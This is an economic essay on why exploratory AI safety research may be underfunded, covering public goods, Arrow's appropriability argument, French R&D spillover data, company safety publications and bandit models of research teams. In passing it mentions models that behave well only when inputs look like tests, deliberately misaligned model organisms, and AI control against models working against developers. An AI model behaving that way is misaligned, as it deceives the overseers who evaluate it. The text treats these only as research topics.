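Economists have tested free-riding in laboratories. In a typical experiment, ten students each get €10 and secretly choose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each student leaves with €20. A student who keeps their €10 while the other nine contribute fully leaves with €28, so purely selfish players would all contribute nothing and leave with €10.

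In practice, total contributions are usually between 40% and 60% of what would be best for the group, so people free-ride less than the simplest theory predicts. Contributions fall when the group plays repeatedly, though not to zero, and rise when players can talk face to face. Students playing for small sums are only a rough guide to companies or foundations, but the effect of communication suggests that a small field whose members talk to one another could do better than a large anonymous one.

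Public goods are harder to fund internationally because no world government can tax states the way a national government taxes its citizens. In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett explains that international agreements must therefore give countries their own reasons to comply. In one of his examples, companies developed effective vaccines for diseases that occur worldwide, but not for those that threaten only the poorest countries. Rich countries would not benefit directly from paying for those vaccines, and companies doubt that governments will reward them once they have spent the money on research.

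Blomquist and colleagues add that a state may hold back on safety because it fears that a rival will spend the same resources on offensive AI or economic advantage. But they point out that a great power can be what the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group", which gains enough from a public good to pay for it whatever others do. Jones finds that large spending is worthwhile for Americans even without counting benefits to other countries, which would make the United States such a group. If he is right, free-riding between states cannot be the main reason the US spends so little.

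### A new idea and a whole field

Barrett also sorts global public goods into five types by how countries' efforts combine. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, applied his scheme to building superintelligent AI that is safe and benefits everyone. It used only two of the types, and Blomquist and colleagues later suggested AI examples for two more.

| Type | Supply depends on | Barrett's examples | Suggested example in AI |
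|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best single effort | Asteroid defence, knowledge | Solving the technical problems of safe AI (AI Impacts) |
| Aggregate effort | The total of all efforts | Slowing climate change | Developing shared standards for safety assessments (Blomquist and colleagues) |
| Weakest link | The weakest effort | Eradicating a disease | Basic monitoring wherever people develop or use AI (Blomquist and colleagues) |
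| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Not seizing AI's benefits for one country (AI Impacts) |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | None |

AI Impacts considered a future in which governments lead AI development, though they have not led it so far. It expected at least one government to make a serious attempt at the technical problems, provided countries were not racing each other. One country often gains enough from a single-best-effort good to pay for all of it. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book on the subject, writes that countries will still tend to supply too little of such goods without coordination, because each government would rather have another capable country pay.

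A new idea fits the single-best-effort type well. Once Irving and colleagues had published the idea of debate, the field would have gained little from a second group inventing it independently. Testing whether debate works is closer to an aggregate effort, because each group's experiments add to the others. A field also needs people to train newcomers, build tools and check one another's findings, so its progress depends much more on total effort.

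Nobody knows beforehand which attempt at a new idea will succeed. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success, and an eleventh adds 3.5 percentage points. Although only the successful attempt matters afterwards, the chance of having one depends on how many people try.

Under Barrett's scheme, exploratory work looks easier to supply than an established field. One willing funder can pay for a cheap pilot without any agreement with other funders or countries, whereas a field needs many contributors for years. This somewhat weakens the view that free-riding harms new ideas most, although the one funder still has to recognise that the idea is worth trying.

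### Where the public-good label fits badly

Blomquist and colleagues conclude that the "public good" label helps explain underinvestment and justify cooperation between countries, but that applying it to AI safety raises serious difficulties. They recommend further research rather than particular policies.

One difficulty is deciding what the public good is. A 2024 statement by leading AI scientists who met in Venice focused on safety measures and ways of verifying them, while the Manhattan Declaration, signed the same month, focused on scientific understanding. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that knowledge might itself be a public good or only a means of supplying one, as medical knowledge is a means of improving public health.

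A deeper problem is that safety research can also make AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues think that some work is easy to separate from capabilities, such as testing protocols, incident response plans, and shutdown mechanisms. They consider other work closely tied to capabilities, including reliability improvements and methods, such as debate, for overseeing systems that are hard for humans to supervise. States and companies may be reluctant to share such work with their rivals. Some companies may also describe ordinary product improvements as safety research, a practice critics call "safety-washing".

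This changes the sum in Samuelson's condition, because some effects on other people may be harmful. If the $100,000 pilot were worth $400,000 to the ten organisations but did $350,000 of harm to everyone else by speeding up dangerous capabilities, its net benefit before costs would be $50,000. That is less than the pilot's cost, so society would be better off without it. One of the paper's suggestions is that trusted intermediaries pass on the main safety findings while withholding sensitive technical details.

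Calling AI safety a public good might also affect who feels responsible for it. If it is everyone's job, the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems may find it easier to avoid blame. Poorer countries may suspect that rules made in the name of a global good will slow their own development, as some did in climate negotiations. Sharing results lets more people benefit from existing research, but it can reduce the reward for doing more, and companies might cut their research budgets if others expect them to give away the results while paying all the costs.

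### The missing step to exploratory research

None of this shows that exploratory research is worse off than other safety research. If the $100,000 paid for a routine extension of an established method instead of an untried idea, and the results were again worth $40,000 to each of ten organisations, no organisation would fund it alone either. The calculation depends on how large the benefit is and who receives it, not on how well established the idea was at the start.

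*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that primary research, the kind that opens up new methods, typically has large spillovers and requires upfront spending, so there is good reason to suspect that society gets too little exploratory safety research. But established projects can have both features too. A large set of safety tests, for instance, may be expensive to build and almost free to copy. The paper also acknowledges that nobody knows what mix of primary and incremental research AI safety will need.

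The public-good explanation for why exploratory work is especially underfunded depends on its funders keeping a smaller share of the benefit than funders of established work do. Suppose an established project and an exploratory one each cost $100,000 and are each worth $400,000 to society. A company that can capture $120,000 of the benefit from the established project will fund it, but it will turn down the exploratory one if it can capture only $40,000. Around 1960, Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow gave general reasons to expect such a difference.

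## Who can capture the benefit of an idea

Nelson and Arrow both worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, when they took up the question. Both argued that a company captures only part of the benefit of the research it pays for, and that this discourages basic research most.

Nelson wrote in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that successful basic research projects often have "practical value in many fields", a passage quoted in *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019). Most companies sell products in only a few of those fields, so companies with many product lines should be more willing to pay for basic research. Du Pont, for example, expected to have a use for almost any breakthrough in a new area of chemistry, so it let the chemist Wallace Carothers explore that area with no product in mind, and his work led to nylon.

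Nelson also assumed that nobody could patent a basic finding, but in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006) he admitted he had been wrong. American courts have long allowed patents on purified natural substances, and one patent he discusses covered any antibody that binds to a particular molecule on the surface of stem cells. Such patents let the owner capture more of the benefit. Nelson still thought they were a mistake, because a technology advances fastest when many people try competing approaches, and the owner of a finding they all need can decide who gets to try.

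### Arrow's paradox

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes research as the production of information. Society does best if everybody can use information for free once it exists, but then the producer earns nothing. If the producer sells it instead, the first buyer can copy and resell it.

Finding that first buyer is also hard. Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they know it, and once they know it they don't need to pay. Arrow called this a "fundamental paradox". He suggested that buyers might instead rely on the average past value of similar information.

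Researchers with unusually good ideas may be unable to sell them for what they are worth. Suppose that one in 20 untested ideas for detecting deception in AI models is worth $1 million to an AI company, and the other 19 are worthless. A company that can't tell them apart will pay at most $50,000 for any of them, their average value. If an idea needs $100,000 of work before it is ready to sell, a researcher who hopes to live off the sale won't do the work, even with good reason to believe that theirs is the valuable one. Explaining the idea well enough to convince the company would let the company use it without paying.

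Patents solve only part of the problem. Using information tends to reveal it, employees take it with them to new jobs, and it is hard to say where one idea ends and another begins. Arrow imagined an inventor who discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat, which prompts another inventor to test chemically related metals. The second inventor ought to pay for using the original discovery, and so should anyone who benefits from the new tests, but a patent law that required all these payments would be impossibly complicated. A new framing of a safety problem would be at least as hard to own as the hint that related metals might also resist heat.

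In Arrow's account, underinvestment is worst in basic research because its results serve only as an input to other research. It is harder to charge for that use than for use in a product. People are also more likely to underestimate the value of the results, because it depends on discoveries nobody has made yet.

Early on, researchers have little reason to prefer one line of investigation to another. Arrow therefore recommended starting with a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as evidence comes in. This requires projects to share what they learn, but a company that wants to profit from its findings has reason not to share them.

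Even perfect patents would leave some of the benefit with other people, and bigger inventions would leave more. Arrow showed this by considering an inventor who licenses a cheaper production method to competing manufacturers. Suppose a product costs $60 to make and competition keeps its price at $60. Customers would take 100 units if it were free, and they buy one fewer for every dollar on the price, so manufacturers sell 40. If a new method cuts the cost to $50, the inventor can charge a royalty of at most $10 per unit, because manufacturers can go back to the old method. At that royalty, the price stays at $60 and the inventor collects the whole gain of $400.

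If a radical new method cuts the cost to $10, the inventor earns the most by charging a royalty of $45 a unit. The price falls to $55, sales rise to 45 units, and the inventor collects $2,025 while customers gain about $212. If manufacturers could use the methods for free, society would gain $450 from the small improvement and $3,250 from the radical one. The inventor collects 89% of that benefit for the small improvement but only 62% for the radical one. Arrow tentatively concluded that the market is biased against major inventions even when inventors can enforce their licences.

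Arrow also expected companies to do too little research because it is risky, even if they could capture all of the benefit. They can't insure themselves against failure, because a researcher who gets paid either way has less reason to succeed. A large company can partly avoid this problem by running many small projects at once. Risk is therefore a poor explanation for why a company as large as Google would turn down a cheap pilot, and a better explanation is that the company couldn't capture enough of the benefit.

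### Two projects of equal cost

Appropriability affects which research gets done as well as how much. Let $C$ be the cost of a project, $V$ its benefit to society and $a$ the share of that benefit that the company paying for it can capture. Society gains from the project if $V > C$, but the company gains only if $aV > C$. Suppose a company is choosing between refining an accepted safety method and exploring a new one:

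| | Refining an accepted method | Exploring a new method |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Benefit to society | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Share the company captures | 60% | 8% |
| Benefit to the company | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| Company's net gain | $20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Society's net gain | $100,000 | $900,000 |

The company will refine the accepted method, even though exploring the new one would do nine times as much net good. Both projects pass Samuelson's test, because each one's total benefit to everyone exceeds its cost. If the company doubled its research budget, it would look for more refinements with similar returns and still not explore the new method.

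The problem in this example comes from the gap between 60% and 8%. If the company could capture 60% of the benefit from either project, it would fund both and prefer the exploratory one, which would bring it $600,000. If it could capture only 8% from either, it would fund neither. When companies capture a low share of the benefit from all research, they fund too little research overall, but the mix shifts away from exploratory work only if exploratory projects have larger spillovers than established ones.

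Large spillovers don't always stop a company from exploring, because a small share of a very large benefit may be enough. The company would break even on the exploratory project if it captured 10% of the benefit, but it would need to capture 50% to break even on the refinement.

### Evidence that basic research has larger spillovers

Akcigit and colleagues tried to measure the difference using data on French companies from 2000 to 2006. A government survey recorded how much each company spent on basic research, which has no specific application in view, and on applied research, which is meant to meet a known need. The final sample had 13,708 observations, each covering one company in one year.

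Nobody can observe spillovers directly, so Akcigit and colleagues used Nelson's argument about companies with many product lines. If basic discoveries are useful across industries, a company that operates in more industries can use more of what it discovers, so it should devote a larger share of its research budget to basic work. The French companies that operated in more industries did devote a larger share to it. The researchers also used patent citations to estimate how much later inventions built on each kind of research, and then fitted a model of the whole economy to the data.

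One study estimated that the companies doing basic research failed to capture 68% of its spillovers to other industries. The resulting misallocation of research cost people the equivalent of 4.6 percentage points of their consumption. Total spending on research was not far below the best level, but companies did too little basic research and too much applied research, partly because spillovers from basic discoveries made applied work more profitable.

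A subsidy for all research can also fund projects that are worth less than they cost. In the two-project example, a 25% subsidy would reduce the company's cost to $75,000, and it would then explore the new method. But the company would also go ahead with a $100,000 refinement that brings it $80,000 and is worth only $90,000 to society. Akcigit and colleagues found that a uniform subsidy did little good for this reason. The best policy in their model paid 49% of the cost of basic research and 11% of the cost of applied research. Companies might relabel applied projects to get the higher rate, but the policy still helped as long as they mislabelled less than about half of them.

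These numbers depend heavily on the model. Akcigit and colleagues show that a simplified version can produce too much or too little of either kind of research, so they did not build their conclusion into the model. In their main version, they assume that applied research improves only the industry it targets, which accounts for some of the contrast, but they also ran a version without that assumption. Earlier studies they review found that basic research raised a company's own productivity considerably more than applied research did. Companies can therefore gain a lot from basic research even when most of the benefit goes to others.

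Basic research also differs from exploratory research. Most exploratory safety work has a practical aim, so it would not fit the definition in the French survey. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a report on government support for computing, treats the two as closely related. It describes "exploratory, open research" as what people usually call basic science, though it calls the label unsatisfactory. After studying the transistor, Nelson similarly concluded that much of what scientists call basic research starts from a practical puzzle, such as why a device works.

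Arrow's reasoning applies to exploratory work better than the French numbers do, because it depends on how people use the results, not on what motivated the research. A pilot mainly tells people whether to do more research, so most of its value comes through later projects, many of them at other organisations. The average exploratory project therefore plausibly has larger spillovers, but a company that tries a strange training method on its own model and keeps the results secret may capture most of the benefit. Nobody appears to have measured the difference for AI safety research.

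### What AI companies chose to study

If companies favour research whose benefits they can capture, their publications should show it. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They counted papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author worked there, and put each into the one category that fitted it best. These figures are now history, but they come with predictions about which kinds of research companies would take up later:

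| Category | Papers | Share | Prediction in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% | Stay common |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's internal workings) | 19 | 24% | Stay common |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | Stay common |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Stay common |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Grow somewhat |
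| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Grow somewhat |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Grow somewhat |
| Safety by design (building systems that are safe from the start) | 2 | 3% | Lag |
| Model organisms (models made to misbehave so that researchers can study them) | 1 | 1% | Lag |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from interactions between AI systems) | 0 | 0% | Lag |
| Control of untrusted AI systems | 0 | 0% | Grow somewhat |

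The four largest categories made up 86% of the papers. To predict what would happen next, Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives. Safety research might improve a company's reputation with customers and possible recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful.

They expected these incentives to remain weak in three areas. Safety by design needs long foundational work and might mean giving up deep learning, the method behind all the companies' main products. Research on model organisms could alarm the public, encourage regulation, and give courts evidence that a company knew its product might be unsafe. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear who is to blame, so each company has less reason to work on preventing it.

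The count sorts papers by subject, so it can't show what share was exploratory. It also leaves out unpublished work and missed some relevant work. For example, Google DeepMind had a team working on interactions between AI agents, but none of the team's papers met the search criteria.

The largest category, work on human feedback, ranged from methods companies already used to speculative ones such as debate. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the usable methods, because these would benefit them sooner and more reliably.

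Testing these predictions properly would take a new count of company papers, but two papers from 2025 and 2026 already go against them. In OpenAI's June 2025 study of emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues did model-organism research by deliberately producing misaligned models and testing a way to repair them. Google DeepMind's debate training in 2026 was work at the speculative end of human feedback. Two papers can't show how the overall mix has changed, and neither covers safety by design or multi-agent safety.

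Both projects also built on ideas others had already published. Delaney and colleagues expected the same pattern for control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers. They thought companies would take it up if outside researchers first showed it was promising. If this is typical, companies will do plenty of safety research in new areas but leave others to pay for finding them.

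### When safety research pays

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how profitable safety research can be. People compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method for safety, but it also made chatbots much more helpful.

*What just happened?*, a critical history by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, traces RLHF from agents that learned simple behaviours in toy environments to language models. This work led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could follow instructions. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used techniques from InstructGPT in ChatGPT.

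People disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. *What just happened?* disputes this, citing the InstructGPT comparison and the erratic behaviour of an early Microsoft chatbot that it says had no RLHF training. In either case, OpenAI could still profit from the method after publishing it, because it was selling a product rather than the idea. The benefit to society is harder to judge, since ChatGPT also drew many billions of dollars into AI development.

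The same history shows how commercial value can affect the direction of safety research. Around 2018, Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each had a proposal, debate in Irving's case, for supervising AI systems whose work humans can't easily check. According to *What just happened?*, their later engineering was mostly RLHF and quickly lost its connection to those proposals. Money is one possible reason. Another is that RLHF already worked on simple tasks, while debate could not yet be fully tested.

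### Rare disasters and other motives

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* explains why the success of RLHF might not extend to other safety research. Companies have good reason to work on safety problems that annoy customers every day. For example, a company that stopped its chatbot from making things up would gain a large advantage over its competitors. Preventing a catastrophe that may never happen brings no such advantage, especially for a startup whose investors want rapid growth.

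Trout also expects spillovers and upfront costs to hold back exploratory research. Economists find that spillovers are more common for intangible assets such as algorithms than for physical ones, and nearly everything safety research produces is intangible. Trout counts improvements to RLHF as incremental work that companies will pay for. But many experts doubt that such improvements will be enough for more powerful systems. The alternatives they propose, such as systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, would need scientific breakthroughs.

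Some of Trout's evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks is indirect. He cites reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling superhuman AI, and an earlier survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" priority when the examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which he takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. Companies might rush their tests even if they could capture every benefit of their research, so this evidence supports his point about rare disasters better than his point about spillovers. Trout works for a company that insures AI products, and he proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy.

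One reply is that companies have other reasons to do safety research. It can attract talented researchers and reassure customers, and many employees care about it for its own sake. Arrow himself thought non-financial motives were important in basic research. The forum post *R&D is a Huge Externality* also points out that even an owner who is about to retire benefits from long-term research, because the price of the company reflects its future prospects.

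Mechanistic interpretability is some of the best evidence for this reply. Delaney and colleagues expected few customers to notice progress in it and any commercial benefits to be indirect, but it was still the second-largest category of papers. Anthropic wrote most of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain this better than ordinary business incentives. Anthropic researchers also pioneered work on model organisms, despite the risk to the company's reputation.

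These other motives probably increase total safety research, but they don't all favour exploratory work. A company improves its reputation through work that outsiders can recognise as good. Interpretability impresses the researchers a company wants to hire, while speculative long-term projects attract less public attention. Employees' values could give a company more reason than reputation does to support unproven ideas. However, Delaney and colleagues left values out of their predictions because they couldn't tell which kinds of research those values would favour, and because companies might care more about profit as the stakes rose.

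Companies are also only part of the field. In his 2006 essay, Nelson criticised economists, including his younger self, for treating universities and public laboratories only as remedies for market failure. The fact that companies do something badly doesn't show how well other institutions do it. In 2024, for example, a British government agency was already putting £59 million into AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, an area the companies had largely left alone. Whether exploratory work gets done therefore also depends on researchers outside companies and what they stand to gain.

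### Credit for ideas and credit for results

Academic science avoids Arrow's paradox through the priority rule, which gives credit for a discovery to whoever establishes it first, usually by publishing. Researchers give their findings away and gain a reputation, which helps them get jobs and grants. Anyone can then use the discovery without first agreeing on a price.

This can reward exploratory research well if it produces a clear result, as it did for Betley's group.

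Under the priority rule, someone who supplies only the question gets less credit. Suppose a researcher remarks over lunch that a model might behave well only when its input looks like a test. A colleague designs an experiment to find out, and a company team runs it on a large model. The colleague and the team will probably write the paper, and the researcher who had the idea may get a line in the acknowledgements.

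Some framings do earn their authors credit. Hubinger and colleagues set out theirs in a long paper, which gave later researchers something to cite.

The rule may also encourage researchers to keep rough ideas to themselves. Suppose posting an idea earns one unit of credit, while a paper with both the idea and a successful test earns ten. A researcher working alone has a 50% chance of completing the test. If she posts the idea now, a larger team has an 80% chance of completing it and will get the credit for the result. She can expect five units if she keeps the idea to herself and one if she posts it, so she has a reason to wait, even though posting would make the field more likely to get an answer. In a small field where people remember who suggested what, a post might earn her much more than one unit and change her decision.

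A philanthropic funder can relieve some of this pressure. The buyer in Arrow's argument wants the information for its own use and has no reason to pay after hearing it, whereas a funder wants someone to do the work. The researcher can therefore describe her idea to a funder with less fear of losing the money, though the funder might still prefer to give it to a better-known team.

Researchers get the least credit for exploration that rules out a direction. Someone who spends three months finding that an idea does not work could save ten other people the same three months, but she has made no discovery that they would cite.

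## When to try an uncertain idea: free-riding, deadlines and automated research

Since even a failed trial is useful to teams that didn't run it, each research team has a reason to let another go first. Economists study this choice with models of slot machines, or "bandits", in which players learn how well an unfamiliar machine pays only by playing it or watching others play. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extended the problem from one player to many, which makes information a public good. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) introduced a simpler version, with short formulas for when to stop trying.

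The paper's examples are health authorities testing a drug and oil companies exploring a new site, but the model also fits research. Each of $N$ teams divides its time between an established agenda, which brings the team a benefit of $s$ per year, and one untried idea. The idea is either good for every team or useless for every team. If it is good, a team working on it full time has an average of $\lambda$ successes per year, at random times, and these bring an average benefit of $g$ per year, where $g > s$. If the idea is useless, it brings no benefit.

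All the teams start with the same probability $p$ that the idea is good, and they see one another's efforts and results. A single success proves that the idea is good, and everyone then switches to it. Until then, $p$ keeps falling. Later benefits count for less, at a discount rate of $r$ per year.

### When a trial is worth its cost

Trying the idea costs a team $s - gp$ per year, the benefit of established work minus what the trial itself can be expected to bring in. In return, the team has successes at an expected rate of $\lambda p$ per year. The first one lets it earn an extra $g - s$ every year from then on, which is worth $(g-s)/r$ today. A team working alone should stop when the cost equals the expected gain:

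$$s - gp = \lambda p\,\frac{g-s}{r}, \quad\text{so}\quad p_1 = \frac{rs}{rg + \lambda(g-s)}.$$

If all the teams act jointly, each success counts $N$ times, because every team can use it. They should stop at a lower probability:

$$p_N = \frac{rs}{rg + N\lambda(g-s)}.$$

Both thresholds come from rearranging a formula that Keller and colleagues derive. Suppose there are ten teams, with $s=1$, $g=4$, $r=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, so a good idea takes an average of five years' full-time work to produce its first success. A lone team stops when the probability that the idea is good falls to 10%, and ten teams acting jointly stop at about 1.6%.

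In one example, an idea has a 5% chance of being good and costs a team 0.8 per year to try. Successes would come at an expected rate of 0.01 per year, and the first would be worth 30 to each team, so the expected gain per year is 0.3 for the team that tries the idea and 3.0 for all ten teams together. The total gain is almost four times the cost, but no team would pay for the trial alone. The $100,000 pilot study had the same problem, but here the teams don't know whether the idea will work and learn more as they try it.

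Once the probability is below 25%, the lone team would get more immediate benefit from established work, but it keeps trying the uncertain idea down to 10% because it might learn something valuable. It ignores only what the other nine teams would learn.

If an idea starts with a 20% chance of being good, a lone team gives up after about four years without a success. Ten teams acting jointly would put in almost 14 team-years before giving up, in less than 17 months. If the idea is good, the lone team has a 56% chance of finding out before it gives up, compared with 94% for the ten teams.

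### Ten teams that don't cooperate

Keller and colleagues worked out what happens when each team looks after its own interests. They looked for equilibria, sets of plans in which no team can do better by changing only its own plan. In the only equilibrium where all the teams behave alike, they stop at the lone-team threshold, however many teams there are.

The teams also slow down long before that. By Keller and colleagues' formula, the ten teams in the example all work on the idea full time only while its probability is above about 24%. At 20%, their combined effort is about that of one full-time team. At 15%, it is about a seventh of one team's effort, although a team with no others to wait for would still work on the idea full time. In this range, adding teams slows the trial.

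Teams can do better by taking turns, with one trying the idea while the others wait. The more evenly they share the work, the faster they learn. But if they change roles only a limited number of times, the last team to try has no reason to continue below the lone-team threshold. Keller and colleagues found that teams can avoid this by swapping roles over smaller and smaller steps, so that no team is ever the last. Exploration can then continue below the lone-team threshold and almost to the joint threshold, though more slowly than it should.

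That escape may not be available in practice. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) points out that it has no equivalent when teams can change their plans only at fixed intervals, such as quarterly meetings or grant renewals. The paper shows that if a single success settles whether the idea works and the intervals are very short, then even in the best equilibrium, teams stop trying the idea at the same threshold as a team working alone.

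Free-riding is less of a problem when evidence arrives gradually. Bolton and Harris found that a team may then try an idea partly because an encouraging result would lead others to run more trials that it can learn from. This motive disappears in Keller and colleagues' model, because the first success leaves nothing more to learn. In a related model, Keller and Rady (2010) found that at least one team keeps trying below the lone-team threshold. Hörner and colleagues show that when evidence drifts steadily up and down, teams can explore as much as they would if they decided jointly, provided they all stop as soon as one of them stops contributing.

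Early safety research often looks more like this gradual case. The experiments on debate moved opinion a little at a time, in both directions, and no single result has proved the idea good. The lone-team threshold may therefore exaggerate the problem for such ideas. However, gradual evidence only makes full cooperation possible. To sustain it, teams still have to notice when someone stops contributing and be willing to stop too. Hoelzemann and Klein ran a laboratory test of the model in which a single success proves the idea good. According to Hörner and colleagues, the subjects in that test tended to take turns, as in Keller and colleagues' simpler equilibria, and did not play the best equilibrium available.

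### If time is short

A common objection to exploratory safety research is that there may be too little time for it. If dangerous AI systems could arrive within a few years, researchers should perhaps improve the methods they have instead of testing ideas that will probably fail.

The model can represent a deadline that might come at any time. Suppose safety research could stop being useful at any moment, at a rate of 0.3 per year, so the deadline is about 3.3 years away on average. A benefit $t$ years from now counts only if the deadline hasn't passed by then, which has probability $e^{-0.3t}$. Multiplying this by the ordinary discount of $e^{-0.1t}$ gives $e^{-0.4t}$, so the deadline has the same effect as raising $r$ from 0.1 to 0.4.

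The lone-team threshold then rises from 10% to about 18%, and the joint threshold from 1.6% to about 5.3%. The objection is right that there should be less exploration. For example, an idea with a 3% chance of working is no longer worth a joint trial.

But a short deadline makes free-riding more harmful. For the idea that starts at 20%, a lone team now gives up after seven months instead of four years. Ten teams acting jointly should still put in about 7.5 team-years, which takes them nine months. If the idea is good and the deadline doesn't come first, the lone team has an 11% chance of finding out and the joint teams have a 78% chance. A lone team would need five years on average to get a success from a good idea, while ten teams would need six months. A short deadline is therefore a reason to try fewer ideas, with more teams on each.

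If there is a deadline on a known date, a team should explore early, because information becomes less valuable as the date approaches. The threshold for trying an idea therefore rises, and in the last weeks the team should try only ideas above 25%, which already bring more immediate benefit than established work.

The objection also assumes that established work is worth a lot. Suppose people expect existing methods to fail on the systems that matter, and so value established work half as much, $s=0.5$. With the same deadline, the thresholds fall to 8.7% and 2.3%, close to their values without a deadline. Two people who agree that time is short can therefore still disagree about exploration if only one of them thinks the established agendas will be good enough.

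### Several ideas and several teams

In Keller and colleagues' model, the teams are identical and choose between one established agenda and one idea. *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2019) studied two players of unequal ability. The total amount of experimentation was the same in every equilibrium, but its speed varied.

The assumption that teams see one another's failures matters more, since safety researchers often don't publish theirs. If the ten teams in the first example worked in complete secrecy, each would spend four years on the idea before giving up, for a total of 40 team-years. That is almost three times what they would spend jointly, and a team that succeeded would be the only one to benefit. Secrecy therefore replaces free-riding with duplicated work. The model also has no priority rule, so a team gets nothing extra for succeeding first.

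When a field has several ideas to pursue, it has to decide how to divide its researchers among them. Philosophers of science call this the division of cognitive labour, after a 1990 paper by Philip Kitcher. He argued that a scientific community can do better when some of its members work on an approach that even they think is less likely to succeed than another.

For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that an established approach can solve a problem and, independently, a 20% chance that a new one can. If an approach can work, each team on it has a 50% chance of making it work. If ten teams all work on the established approach, the chance of a solution is 60%. If six work on the established approach and four on the new one, it is 67%. The tenth team on the established approach adds only 0.06 percentage points, while moving that team to the new approach adds 4.

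A team that cares only about making its own approach work will choose the established one, where its chance is 30% instead of 10%. A team that wants credit may choose differently. If only one team gets the credit for each working approach, and every team on that approach is equally likely to get it, each of ten teams on the established approach has a 6% chance of credit. A team that moved alone to the new approach would have a 10% chance. In this example, teams stop moving when two are on the new approach, which brings the chance of a solution to 66%. Kitcher noticed that such impure motives could help a field, and Michael Strevens (2003) developed the point into a defence of the priority rule.

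Sharing results can also reduce diversity. Kevin Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who faced a bandit problem, always chose the option that looked best, and learned only from connected colleagues. Communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better option. When everyone saw every result, a few unlucky early trials could make the whole community drop a good idea. Zollman's scientists never tried anything just to learn from it, so this problem is separate from free-riding.

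AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argues similarly for neglected approaches. It thinks there are many plausible ways to make AI safe, that established agendas cover only a few, and that someone should deliberately look for the rest. The ten-team example supports part of this, because the first team on a new approach can add much more than the tenth on an old one. But neglect doesn't make an idea more likely to work. Other researchers may have tried it privately and given up, in which case it is less likely to work than it seems to someone unaware of those attempts.

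### How automation changes the thresholds

AI systems that do research could make trials much faster. In the formulas, the joint threshold depends on $N$ and $\lambda$ only through their product, so one team that works ten times as fast should try the same ideas that ten slower teams would try jointly. But the gap remains, because the other nine teams speed up too.

Automation may also make established work more productive, which has the opposite effect because every hour spent on a new idea then costs more. With the deadline still in place ($r=0.4$), the model gives these results:

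| Effect of automation | Lone-team threshold | Joint threshold | Chance that a lone team finds out a 20% idea is good | Same chance for ten joint teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 5.3% | 11% | 78% |
| Trials are ten times as fast ($\lambda=2$) | 5.3% | 0.65% | 78% | 97% |
| Established work is worth twice as much ($s=2$) | 40% | 14% | 0% | 33% |
| Both | 14% | 1.9% | 33% | 92% |

The last two columns assume that the idea is good and that the deadline doesn't come first. All the rows keep $g$ at 4, so each success is worth a tenth as much in the rows with faster trials. If successes kept their value, the thresholds would fall further.

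Whether automation favours exploration therefore depends on which kind of work it speeds up more. If AI agents mostly improve established methods, teams have more reason to stay with them. But even then, automation could favour exploration if researchers' time is the scarce resource. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting directions than people to work on them. Agents that took over the established work could free those people to try uncertain ideas while giving up less other work.

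### Problems that come with a score

Wen and colleagues, who did part of the work at Anthropic, gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* explains that the weak model stands in for humans who will have to oversee systems smarter than themselves. The agents were scored on how much of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model's upper limit their training closed, and they outperformed human researchers.

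In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) repeated the exercise on ten known failures, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, and trained a small model with each method for about half an hour. A separate program scored each result on three to five tests and rejected methods that made the model clearly less capable. The agents shared their results on a forum.

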